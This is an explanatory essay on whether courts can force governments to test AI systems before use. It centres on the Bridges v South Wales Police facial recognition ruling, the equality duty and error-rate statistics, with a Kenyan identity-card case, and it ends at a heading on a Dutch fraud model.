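# Courts as a means of forcing governments to test AI systems before using them

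## Judicial review and the argument that it can force testing

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system's accuracy, bias or dangers, and recording the result, before using it. Public bodies now run AI systems that affect large numbers of people, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd or helps officials decide who should receive a benefit. People affected by these systems have sometimes gone to court, arguing that the public body broke a legal duty to test the system first. In Britain the usual route is judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made a good decision.

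Only some government software raises the issue. The British government keeps a public register of its algorithmic tools, and *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* provides a workable definition of the relevant ones. A tool counts if it significantly influences decisions that directly or indirectly affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. An effect on someone's rights or eligibility for a programme is enough. The definition would exclude a spell-checker but include a program that ranks benefit claims for fraud investigation, even where an official takes the final decision.

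What testing covers depends on the system. To measure accuracy, testers run the system on cases whose right answers they already know and count the mistakes. They can break the count down by sex, ethnicity or age, since a low overall error rate may hide a high one in a particular group. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, which is guidance for police forces, also covers security testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses in the tool and "red teams" deliberately attack it. Another check in the guidance is to run the tool and see whether staff can predict and explain its decisions. The College, the professional body for police in England and Wales, notes that a force that finds bias in bought-in software may have few ways to correct it because it cannot access the code.

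Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their testers also look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help someone make a weapon. This kind of test gives evidence of what a model can do when someone tries to draw out a capability, but it does not produce an error rate. A reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

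The British government already accepts the case for testing. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a Central Digital and Data Office blog post, lists the risks of not testing: unfair outcomes, failures in unforeseen situations, and unnoticed declines in performance. One principle in the government's *AI Playbook Posters* is to test tools fully before they go live. A cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public, though departments may adapt it to their own circumstances. Such guidance does not bind departments as a statute does, so a claimant who wants a court to insist on testing has to find a binding duty elsewhere.

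### What judicial review is

*Judicial review*, a guide for the public from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, explains that a claimant challenges the way a public body made a decision. The court will not replace the decision with the one it would have preferred, so someone who simply thinks the decision was wrong should look for an appeal or some other remedy.

Lawyers still group the grounds for judicial review under three headings: illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality. Lord Diplock set these out in 1984, in a case about trade unions at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the publisher Legal Action Group reproduces the passage in its guide to judicial review. According to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, a public body acts illegally if it exceeds its powers, misunderstands the law it is applying or uses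 a power for an improper purpose. Procedural impropriety includes failing to follow steps that a statute requires, such as consulting people first. Irrationality means a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. *Judicial review*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes this as a very high standard that claimants rarely meet.

These grounds matter to someone challenging the use of an untested AI system. If a statute requires the public body to assess something before acting, a court can find that skipping the assessment was a breach without taking any view on the technology. Without such a statute, the claimant may have to argue that no reasonable body would have used the system untested, which is far harder.

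The Human Rights Act 1998 adds another ground for review, since public authorities must not act incompatibly with the rights it protects unless Parliament has left them no choice. On this ground, judges go somewhat beyond reviewing process. To decide whether an interference with privacy is proportionate, for instance, they must weigh its benefit to the public against its harm to the people affected.

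Elsewhere, courts review only the process by which a decision was made, for a constitutional reason. Parliament gives ministers, councils and chief constables the power to decide, and they answer for their decisions politically. Judges have no such mandate and often lack the expertise. A duty to test fits well within this restriction because it governs how a public body reaches a decision and leaves the result to that body. A judge can hold that a police force should have measured its software's error rate without saying what error rate would be acceptable. The restriction has a drawback for claimants because, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary points out, a public body that loses may be free to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

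A court that finds against a public body can quash its decision, which often means the body has to decide again. It can also order the body to do something or to stop, or grant a declaration, which formally states that conduct was unlawful but doesn't order anyone to stop. Few claims get that far. The Institute for Government counted 3,597 claims in the High Court in 2018, of which 184, about 5%, reached a full hearing. The government side won half of those and lost 40%, so about one claim in fifty ended in a judgment against it. That figure probably understates the effect of judicial review, because some of the other claims were settled, and a public body may settle by giving way.

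In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows courts to set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or otherwise contrary to law. Judges generally review only the record that the agency had before it, and check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation.

### How police facial recognition works

The leading British case on an untested AI system concerned facial recognition. The campaigner Edward Bridges won it against South Wales Police in 2020 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Press Summary*, 2020). Facial recognition is well suited to testing because its mistakes are easy to define and count.

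POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes three stages of facial recognition in a 2026 briefing. The software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score. The score measures only resemblance, so someone has to choose a face-match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match.

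Live facial recognition applies this to people walking past a camera. The police first draw up a watchlist of images of people they are looking for, usually suspects or people wanted by the courts but sometimes missing or vulnerable people. When a passing face scores above the threshold against an image on the list, the software sends an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. POST reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live recognition by March 2026, and that cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024.

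Retrospective facial recognition compares a still image taken earlier, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with a database of known faces. All police forces in England and Wales can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the database's software. They run around 25,000 searches a month. Each search produces a ranked list of the closest faces. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Police treat a match as intelligence to follow up, not as evidence. South Wales and Gwent officers also use a phone app to photograph someone in front of them and try to find that person's name.

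These systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive matches someone to the wrong person, and a false negative fails to recognise someone whose picture is in the database. According to the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police want but also flags more people wrongly, and raising it does the reverse. The manufacturer supplies a default threshold, but the police choose the one they use.

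Testers measure both errors. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the list whom the software correctly recognises. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the list whom it wrongly matches to someone on it. In the College of Policing's example, a system that recognises nine out of ten listed people has a true positive rate of 90%, and one false alert for every 1,000 people passing gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. In its guidance, the College treats 0.1% as the maximum false positive rate for most operations.

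The length of the watchlist matters too, since every extra picture is another chance of an accidental resemblance. At the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, at its default threshold of 0.6. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the false positive rate was about 1 in 6,000. With 1,000 images it was about 1 in 60,000. The true positive rate was 89% in both cases. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) contains the general rule. If N is the number of images, T the threshold and c a multiplier, then as long as false positives are rare:

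FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

FPIR stands for the false positive identification rate. A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. An error rate is therefore almost meaningless without the threshold and the size of the watchlist, and a test at one setting is poor evidence about use at another. Thresholds also don't carry over from one product to the next. The Corsight software that the laboratory tested in 2026 has settings such as 55, while the older product has 0.6.

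Police sometimes answer questions about accuracy by pointing to experience. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so about one alert in 200 was wrong. Counted against everyone who walked past, the same errors give a false positive rate of 0.0003%. But the police can't tell from these figures how many people on the watchlist passed by unrecognised, because their records don't include the people the system missed. To measure that, they have to run a test, putting volunteers on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd. Differences between groups are even harder to measure. False positives are so rare at normal settings that Mansfield needed a database of 178,000 faces to study them.

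The two main uses also put different people at risk from a false positive. With live recognition, an officer may stop a passer-by in the street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that with retrospective recognition, the people at risk are those whose custody photographs are already in the database, any of whom may appear on a list of candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with. The laboratory's tests measure only the software, so they don't show how many of its mistakes officers catch.

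### The argument in five steps

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition, though that is due to change. On 4 November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would require independent testing for bias and set up a watchdog able to seek injunctions against forces that break the rules. Until such a law is in force, anyone who wants a court to require testing has to rely on general law. The argument has five steps, and if any one fails, the later ones would have little support.

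1. **The law obliges the public body to find out how a system behaves before using it.** The available duties concern equality, privacy, data protection and fair decision-making in general. A court has to be willing to read into them an obligation to gather evidence about a particular piece of software.

2. **Someone can bring a failure to court in time and obtain a useful order.** The claimant needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring that claim, and needs to know that the system exists. A declaration that arrives years after a trial has finished may be worth little to the people the police scanned.

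3. **The court can tell an adequate evaluation from an inadequate one.** If judges check only that some document exists, a public body can satisfy them with a poor test. If they start to examine thresholds and sample sizes, they come close to the merits, which judicial review is supposed to leave alone.

4. **Rulings change what public bodies do.** A force that loses might commission a serious test, or it might rewrite its paperwork. It might also run the test, find a problem and carry on using the system.

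5. **The same holds for frontier AI models.** Private companies build these models, whereas judicial review is a remedy against public bodies, and it is uncertain whether private citizens could enforce the new statutes on evaluating them. A court would also be looking at tests for dangerous capabilities, where there may be no agreed equivalent of a false positive rate.

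## The equality duty as a duty to find out: the Bridges case

The argument first needs a law that obliges a public body to find out how a system behaves before using it. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found such an obligation in equality law. It held in August 2020 that South Wales Police had broken the law by never checking whether its facial recognition software was more likely to misidentify women or people from minority ethnic groups. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, called this the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Bridges won without claiming that the software was biased, and no one had shown that it was.

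### Two days in Cardiff

South Wales Police led the national trials of facial recognition, with funding from the Home Office. The force first asked for money in January 2017, and by April it had the funding and an agreement to use NeoFace Watch, made by the technology company NEC. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force used its live system, AFR Locate, about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

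Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, was not on any of the watchlists. On 21 December 2017 he was in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, where the police had parked a van with cameras from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. They were looking for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The software produced ten alerts that day. Eight were correct and led to two arrests. Officers did not intervene after one of the two wrong alerts, which implies that they did after the other. Bridges said he came within about ten feet of the van and saw no sign about the cameras before he was close to it.

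On 27 March 2018 Bridges joined a protest outside a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena, where the police had pointed their cameras at the entrance. The software made one match, correctly identifying a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no further action. Nobody could confirm that the cameras had scanned Bridges on either day, because the system deletes the data of people it does not match. The police accepted his account for practical reasons.

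Bridges filed his claim in October 2018 with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. He relied on the right to privacy, data protection law and equality law. The High Court's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019) records that the two sides cooperated because both wanted guidance before the technology spread to the rest of the country, and that their lawyers told the judges no court in the world had yet considered the technology. A Divisional Court of two High Court judges in Cardiff dismissed the claim on every ground in September 2019 (High Court's *Press Summary, R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2019).

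Bridges won his appeal on three of five grounds. The Court of Appeal found that the police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, that their data protection impact assessment was defective as a result, and that they had breached the equality duty. It rejected his arguments that the scans interfered disproportionately with his privacy and that the High Court should have ruled on a policy document about sensitive data. The court granted a declaration and, according to its press summary, the police did not seek to appeal.

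### Where the duty came from

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 contains the public sector equality duty. In exercising its functions, a public authority must have "due regard" to three needs:

- to eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and other conduct that the Act prohibits;
- to promote equal opportunities for people with a particular protected characteristic and those without it;
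- to foster good relations between those groups.

The protected characteristics that mattered in Bridges were race and sex.

The Act also forbids discrimination itself, including indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without justification. A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must produce facts from which a court could infer the disadvantage, which can be impossible when nobody has collected them. In *R (RR) v London Borough of Enfield* (2025), a homeless applicant argued that his council's housing scheme made homeless households with a disabled member wait longer than other homeless households. He had no figures comparing the waiting times, and his discrimination claim failed. A person who walks past a police camera similarly has no way of knowing how often the software is wrong about people like them. Bridges could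 avoid this problem by relying on the equality duty, because he only had to show that the police had not given the risk proper thought.

The duty grew out of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which in 1999 found institutional racism in the police's handling of the murder of a black teenager in London. Parliament responded with the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000, which placed a race equality duty on a wide range of public authorities. An earlier version had covered only local councils. Parliament later extended the duty to other protected characteristics in what is now section 149.

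The Court of Appeal quoted the barrister Karon Monaghan on how the law had changed. Under the old law, only someone who could be shown to have committed an unlawful act was liable. The new duty required public authorities to consider changing their practices even if nobody had proved fault. The judges added that public concern about relations between the police and minority ethnic communities had not diminished since the Inquiry. They thought the duty was valuable because it makes a public body consider whether a policy that seems neutral to it may affect some people more than others.

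Courts had already worked out much of what "due regard" involves. In *Bracking*, a 2013 case against the Work and Pensions Secretary, Lord Justice McCombe summarised the earlier decisions, and the judges in Bridges picked out six of the principles, at paragraph 175:

1. A public body must fulfil the duty before and at the time when it is considering a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and with an open mind. Ticking boxes isn't enough.
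3. It cannot delegate the duty to anyone else.
4. The duty does not end once the policy is in force.
5. A body that lacks the information it needs has to obtain it, often by consulting the groups affected.
6. If the body has considered the matter rigorously and understands the likely effect on equality, it may decide for itself how much weight to give equality against other factors.

The fifth principle requires a public authority to find out relevant facts as well as think about them. McCombe's summary gives consultation as the example. A council planning to close a day centre can learn a good deal by asking the people who use it. But the police could not have learned their software's error rates by asking people in Queen Street, because passers-by don't know whether the software nearly matched them to a suspect. For facial recognition, the principle therefore pointed towards a technical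 test.

### Why the High Court had sided with the police

In April 2017 the police had written an equality impact assessment, a document recording how a policy may affect groups protected by equality law, and headed it "Initial Assessment". Bridges objected that it did not consider that the software might produce more false matches for women or for people from minority ethnic groups. The High Court rejected this objection because public bodies are supposed to consider equality at the earliest realistic stage, and the police had done so at the start of a trial, leaving room to look again as it developed.

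The High Court also thought the police had been given no reason to suspect their software. The main evidence of a risk came from Bridges's expert witness, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Jain explained that the accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the faces used to train it, and that the software may make more mistakes with a group that is poorly represented among them. But he had not examined NeoFace Watch or its training data, so he could not say whether it had this fault. The High Court concluded that the police had acted properly on the information reasonably available to them in 2017, and called the argument that they should have sought more information "mere speculation". It also relied on the fact that an officer checks every alert and that the force was continuing to review its deployments.

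There are good arguments for requiring a public body to investigate only when it has some specific ground for suspicion. Almost anything it buys could work less well for some group, and a police force that had to investigate every possibility would do little else. The Act requires "due" regard, which suggests that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Requiring a specific ground would also tell officials when an inquiry was necessary. And a trial is a natural way to gather evidence about a new technology, so it can seem circular to insist on having the evidence before the trial begins.

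A public body may have no grounds for suspicion only because it hasn't looked. Jain had said that, without knowing what was in the training data, the police would find it difficult to confirm whether the software was biased. The High Court replied that "the opposite is, of course, also true", meaning that the police could not confirm that the software was unbiased either. The court treated this ignorance as a gap in Bridges's case, but he won on appeal because of it.

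### How the Court of Appeal answered

At the appeal hearing, Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, concentrated on the fourth principle, that the duty continues, and put little weight on the faults of the 2017 document. The police had kept scanning people but had carried out no further equality impact assessment since April 2017. This argument allowed the judges to look beyond what an official should have known on a particular day in 2017.

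The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court that there was no evidence of bias in this particular software, but said that to rely on this was "to put the cart before the horse". The positive duty is meant to stop a public body from inadvertently overlooking information it should take into account. If claimants had to prove bias first, the duty would protect only people who already had the information the public body was supposed to obtain. Megan Goulding, a lawyer at Liberty, told other lawyers in a talk that a public authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence to show that it has complied with the duty (Goulding, *Bridges v South Wales Police*, 2021).

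The police next relied on a human check, which required at least two people, one of them a police officer, to decide to act on an alert before anyone stopped a passer-by. The Court of Appeal held that this was beside the point, because the duty concerns how the force reached its decision, not what happens to people afterwards. People also make mistakes, and English judges have long had to warn juries about the danger of mistaken identification, particularly of strangers. Above all, an officer's review of each alert did not show the force whether its software was biased.

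Even when officers check the software's results, its mistakes can still affect one group more than another. Suppose the software wrongly flags 20 people from one group and 10 from another group of the same size, and officers miss one mistake in ten. They will wrongly stop two people from the first group and one from the second. The check has prevented 27 wrongful stops, but members of the first group are still twice as likely to be wrongly stopped. The court may nevertheless have gone too far in treating the check as irrelevant in principle. It accepted elsewhere that what the duty requires depends on the context, and the likely harm from a mistake is surely part of that context. A reliable check might justify a less elaborate inquiry into the software, although it is harder to see how it could justify having no inquiry at all.

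The appeal judges said that the police had the same duty even though they were only running a trial, and that getting the relevant information may be even more important before or during a trial. The High Court had said that reviewing events as they went along was the right approach. The appeal judges' answer deals with the apparent circularity in that reasoning, since a force can test software on stored photographs or on volunteers before trying it on the public. The people in the crowd at this trial were not volunteers, and an alert could lead to a stop or an arrest.

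This part of the ruling may carry less weight than the rest. In *R (DM) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Court of Appeal found it "not entirely clear" what point the High Court had been making about trials, or therefore what the appeal judges in Bridges had meant to correct. The rest of the reasoning in Bridges does not depend on this passage.

### The manufacturer's secret

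The police had also submitted evidence from Paul Roberts, who was responsible for facial recognition products at NEC's British subsidiary and then at Northgate, another company in the group. He said that Jain had described facial recognition products in general and that NeoFace differed in some respects. NEC trained the software in its laboratories and released a new version roughly once a year. The software did not keep learning after a customer bought it. Roberts would not disclose the exact composition, size or sources of the training data, which he said were commercially sensitive. But he said the data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different parts of the world, and that NEC had gone to great trouble and expense to achieve this.

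Jain did not think this was enough. In his second statement, he said that no one could conclude that the software was unbiased without thoroughly evaluating the demographic make-up of the data. The Court of Appeal did not decide who was right, because judicial review is a poor way to settle a scientific disagreement and the judges did not need to settle this one. They pointed out that the police had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, either directly or through independent verification, that the software was free from unacceptable bias. The manufacturer's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but it did not enable the police to discharge their own duty, which they could not delegate.

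This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone challenging software that a public body has bought. A public body can't rely on a supplier's assurance if it has no way of checking it. The judgment is less helpful about what would be enough. The court tends to treat access to the training data as the key to testing the software, but although NEC's secrecy made it impossible to examine that data, the software could still be tested. Balanced training data doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and a tester can measure those rates directly on the finished product, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its 2023 study.

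### What 290 alerts could not show

The police did have some figures of their own. Dominic Edgell, an officer in the force's digital services division, reviewed the deployments from just after the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017 until June 2018. The software had produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were wrong. Edgell broke them down by sex:

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts |
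|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

He also found that 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the wrong alerts were "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias on grounds of sex or ethnicity.

The trouble is that Edgell's figures cover only people who set off an alert. To find out whether the software is more likely to misidentify one group, a tester has to know how many members of each group walked past. If F is the number of people in a group whom the software wrongly flags and N is the number who pass the camera, the rate for that group is F ÷ N. The comparison between groups 1 and 2 is then:

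(F₁ ÷ N₁) ÷ (F₂ ÷ N₂) = (F₁ ÷ F₂) × (N₂ ÷ N₁)

According to Edgell's records, 98.5% of the 208 wrong alerts concerned white north Europeans. That is about 205 alerts, which leaves about three for everyone else. But he had no figures for the other part of the answer, the make-up of the crowd.

Some invented totals show how much this matters. Treat the three remaining people as non-white, and suppose that 20,500 white people walked past the cameras. The 205 wrong alerts then give a rate of 1% for white passers-by. The rate for non-white passers-by depends entirely on how many of them there were:

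| Non-white passers-by | Wrongly flagged | Rate | Compared with white passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | Less than a third as likely |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | Equally likely |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | One and a half times as likely |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | Six times as likely |

Edgell would have seen the same alerts in every row and could have drawn the same conclusion from them. The real crowds were much larger and the real rates much lower, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

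The missing totals might just as easily have helped the police. Given these alerts, the software would have wrongly flagged white and non-white people at the same rate if about 1.4% of the crowd was non-white. The true proportion in Cardiff was very likely higher, in which case the software wrongly flagged non-white people less often than white people. Even that would be weak evidence that it treated them equally well. With a count of only three, chance could account for much of the result. By the usual statistical standard, that count is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8. The result also depends on who is on the watchlist. A false match requires a similar-looking person on the list, so a non-white passer-by may run little risk when nearly everyone on it is white. The same software could behave quite differently with another force's watchlist.

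The figures for men and women are just as hard to interpret. A larger share of the alerts for women were wrong, but men accounted for 124 of the 208 wrong alerts, about 60%. If equal numbers of men and women walked past, the software misidentified men more often. The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera. If few women on the watchlist do, there will be few correct alerts for women, and wrong ones will make up most of the total even if the software misidentifies men and women at the same rate.

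The High Court recorded that Edgell attributed the difference to two faces on the watchlists and saw no sign of a bias against women. Many of the wrong alerts for women involved these two faces, which were so generic that the software kept finding matches for them. The supplier calls such people "lambs". Edgell's explanation might be right, but it leaves open whether the software tends to find women's faces more alike than men's, which would itself be a form of bias. Jain replied that someone needed to analyse the match scores of men and women extensively, including those of people who did not set off an alert.

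The police's barrister, Jason Beer, pointed out that the force could not obtain the missing information because the system deletes it to protect the privacy of passers-by. The Court of Appeal accepted this but held that the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested". It also noted that Edgell was not an expert who could deal with the software's technical side. Since the force could not use the deleted data to check for bias, it needed a separate test, which could, for instance, have used photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity it already knew.

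### How much a public body has to find out

The Court of Appeal said that a public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it may not yet know about how its decision will affect people of different races and sexes. What counts as reasonable depends on the context, and the duty does not require the impossible. The police did not have to prove that their software was fair, but they lost because they had "not done all that they reasonably could". The judges hoped that any force planning to use the technology would want to satisfy itself that it had done everything reasonable to make sure the software was not biased. The Law Gazette reported that the ruling could have significant implications for other forces.

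The judgment does not settle how far a force must go between taking reasonable steps and doing everything reasonable. It does not specify a sample size, a method or who should carry out the test. A force that had made no inquiry at all would struggle to defend that, but one that had commissioned a modest test could argue that a bigger one would have been unreasonably expensive.

The duty also doesn't require any particular test result. Both sides accepted that it is a duty of process, not of outcome. The Court of Appeal insisted that it was still important, because a good process tends to produce better decisions and makes public authorities more accountable. But under the sixth principle, a force that discovers a difference in error rates may decide that the benefits of the software outweigh it, and the equality duty alone would not stop the force from carrying on. If the difference is serious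 enough, someone may be able to sue for discrimination, using the test results as the sort of evidence that the housing applicant in Enfield lacked.

The police in Bridges were in breach of the equality duty before Jain had warned them of anything. The declaration covers the period before and during the scans in December 2017 and March 2018, and Jain signed his first statement in September 2018. Bridges is therefore hard to confine to cases where someone has already warned the public body, even though the police had had Jain's evidence for nearly two years by the time of the appeal. An earlier housing case, *Ward v Hillingdon* (2019), would support that narrower reading. There the Court of Appeal found that a council had not breached the duty when it adopted a ten-year residence rule in 2013, but had done so when it amended the scheme in 2016 without considering refugees and other non-UK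 nationals, because by then someone had drawn its attention to them.

Later judges have interpreted the duty to gather information in different ways. Somers Joce and Tomlinson (2025), in *When are public bodies legally required to proactively collect data*, describe a developing line of cases in which due regard may require a public body to obtain new information. Two of these cases concerned the Home Office, which uses contractors to house destitute people whose asylum claims have failed. In 2020 the High Court found that the Home Office was not monitoring whether contractors housed disabled people on time, even though the contracts made disabled people less profitable to house. In 2024 the court found a similar breach involving pregnant women and new mothers.

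The Court of Appeal put a limit on this in the Enfield case. The trial judge had ruled against the council for failing to keep statistics on the housing it allocated to disabled households. The Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, because section 149 creates no free-standing duty to monitor or collect statistics. A court must first identify the function the public body was exercising, then ask whether it had due regard to equality in exercising it. The council had assessed equality when it adopted its housing scheme, and the official who reviewed the applicant's case had only applied the scheme. The Home Office cases were different because the department could not carry out its own duty to house people without knowing what its contractors were doing.

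In February 2026 the High Court applied the same approach to a claim by a bisexual asylum seeker from Cameroon, who argued that the Home Office should collect statistics on where it housed LGBT+ asylum seekers. The Home Office had told him that he would be housed at Napier Barracks but never moved him there, and the court let his claim go ahead even though it no longer affected him personally (1 Crown Office Row, *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence of Equality Act*, 2026). According to Solicitors Journal's *ACN v Secretary of State*, Mr Justice Poole dismissed the claim because officials decided each case individually, and statistics would not have helped them make those decisions or form the policy. He also noted that there was no evidence of a disproportionate effect on LGBT+ people. On its own, that second point would come close to the reasoning the Court of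 Appeal rejected in Bridges, since the claimant was complaining that nobody had collected the evidence.

The first point is a much weaker objection to a claim about facial recognition, because error rates for different groups are directly relevant to whether a police force should buy the software, which threshold it should set and what it should tell the officers who check the alerts. After Enfield, a claimant would be wise to tie the demand for testing to a decision of that kind. A general complaint that a force has failed to keep statistics on a system already in use would be much easier to defeat.

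## Other duties that courts have turned into a duty to test

Section 149 applies only in Britain, and the Enfield ruling narrows it even there. People challenging government software in other countries have relied on data protection law, the right to privacy and the right to a fair procedure. Bridges himself also relied on data protection law.

Some of the courts in these cases wanted a written assessment of the risks, and others objected that the government kept the workings of the system secret. A court in Buenos Aires went further and required tests of whether the software affects some groups more than others.

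Suppose a council uses software to score benefit claims for fraud risk. A duty to write an assessment might lead an official to record that the software could be biased and that staff review every high score. A duty to disclose would let claimants see which facts raise a score and by how much. To measure the software's mistakes, the council would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including some with low scores, and count how many honest claimants from each group the software had flagged. The council could write the assessment and publish the scoring rules without doing this count.

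### The impact assessment in Bridges

A data protection impact assessment sets out the risks that processing people's data creates for them and how the organisation will reduce those risks. Section 64 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 requires police forces to carry one out before any high-risk processing. South Wales Police had done one for its facial recognition software, and in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* the Court of Appeal rejected some of the criticisms of it. The assessment explained how the software worked and said openly that the force meant to process as many faces as possible at each deployment.

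The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, intervened in the case. The Commissioner's barrister complained, among other things, that the assessment ignored the potential for bias by sex and race. The judges did not decide whether this was a fault. Bridges's ground of appeal alleged two specific errors of law, and the complaint about bias fell outside both.

The police lost on this ground because of a legal mistake. They assumed in their assessment that the scans complied with the right to privacy, but the court had already held that the scans did not, because officers had too much discretion. Having overlooked this problem, the police could not have weighed the risks properly or described how to deal with them. To correct the mistake, they needed to tighten their policies and revise the assessment, but they did not need to test the software.

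A later claimant could try the argument that the court left undecided. Section 64 requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights, and a force can hardly assess the risk of a wrongful stop without knowing how often its software is wrong. The High Court had said that an assessment fails if its author starts from a demonstrably false premise or works "in a manner that is clearly lacking". An assessment that mentions misidentification but gives no error rates is arguably lacking in this way. But the standard is lenient, and a judge might accept a sensible discussion of the risk, particularly if the force could cite published research on similar software.

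The government's 2013 code of practice on surveillance cameras, also considered in the case, came closer to requiring measurement. It said that any use of facial recognition should be "suitably validated", and that operators should regularly check the quality of databases supplied by others. Police forces had to have regard to the code. Ignoring it did not in itself make a force liable, but a court could take the failure into account. The appeal judges focused mainly on the code's lack of any rule about who could go on a watchlist.

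The force's failure to test for bias is more surprising given its own operating procedure, which normally kept children off watchlists because the software was less accurate on young faces. The force therefore knew that accuracy could vary with age, and could easily have asked whether it also varied with sex and ethnicity.

### Kenya's identity card

Kenya's government had carried out no impact assessment for its digital identity scheme. In March 2019 it collected personal and biometric data from people across the country for a new national register. Only afterwards did Parliament pass a Data Protection Act, which came into force on 25 November 2019. In a first case about the scheme, the High Court told the government not to process the data until the Act was operating and a regulatory framework was in place. On 18 November 2020 a minister nevertheless announced that the government would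 use the register to issue a new card, the Huduma Card.

The Katiba Institute, a constitutional research and litigation group, challenged the announcement together with the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai. They relied on section 31 of the new Act, which requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must contain:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
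- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the safeguards and other measures that will address those risks.

In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), the government's side replied that the mass collection had ended before the Act existed. They argued that section 31 created a new obligation and that Parliament had not said it applied to the past. Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected this. He reasoned that the constitution had protected privacy all along and that the Act merely gave effect to that protection. In his view, if the State chose to collect the data first and legislate later, it had to accept that courts would judge its conduct by the later law.

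Ngaah quashed the decision to roll out the card and ordered the government to carry out an impact assessment before processing the data and issuing cards. He refused to prohibit the roll-out as well, because it was unclear whether it had already finished and because the other two orders made a ban largely unnecessary.

These orders were stronger than the declaration that Bridges won, because the government could not lawfully continue until it had done the missing work. The reasoning about timing could also help claimants elsewhere, since governments often start using a system before the relevant law exists, and under Ngaah's approach starting early does not excuse them from complying. However, that part of the ruling depends heavily on Kenya's constitution, and the usual presumption that laws do not apply to the past would be harder to overcome where privacy has no constitutional protection.

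The missing assessment was only a document, and section 31 does not mention error rates. Ngaah had no reason to consider what a good assessment would contain, because the government had not produced any assessment. A biometric register can fail to recognise someone who is on it, and that person may then struggle to obtain a public service. The government could satisfy the wording of section 31 by describing this risk and promising a manual alternative, without finding out how often the failure happens.

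The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the orders. According to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*, the judges refused, saying that the government was already complying and had come to court too late. The University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba for lack of DPIA* describes how the High Court later paused the Huduma Card's successor on the same ground, in another case involving the Katiba Institute. The government had apparently launched this similar project without an assessment, despite having already lost a case over a missing one.

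### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

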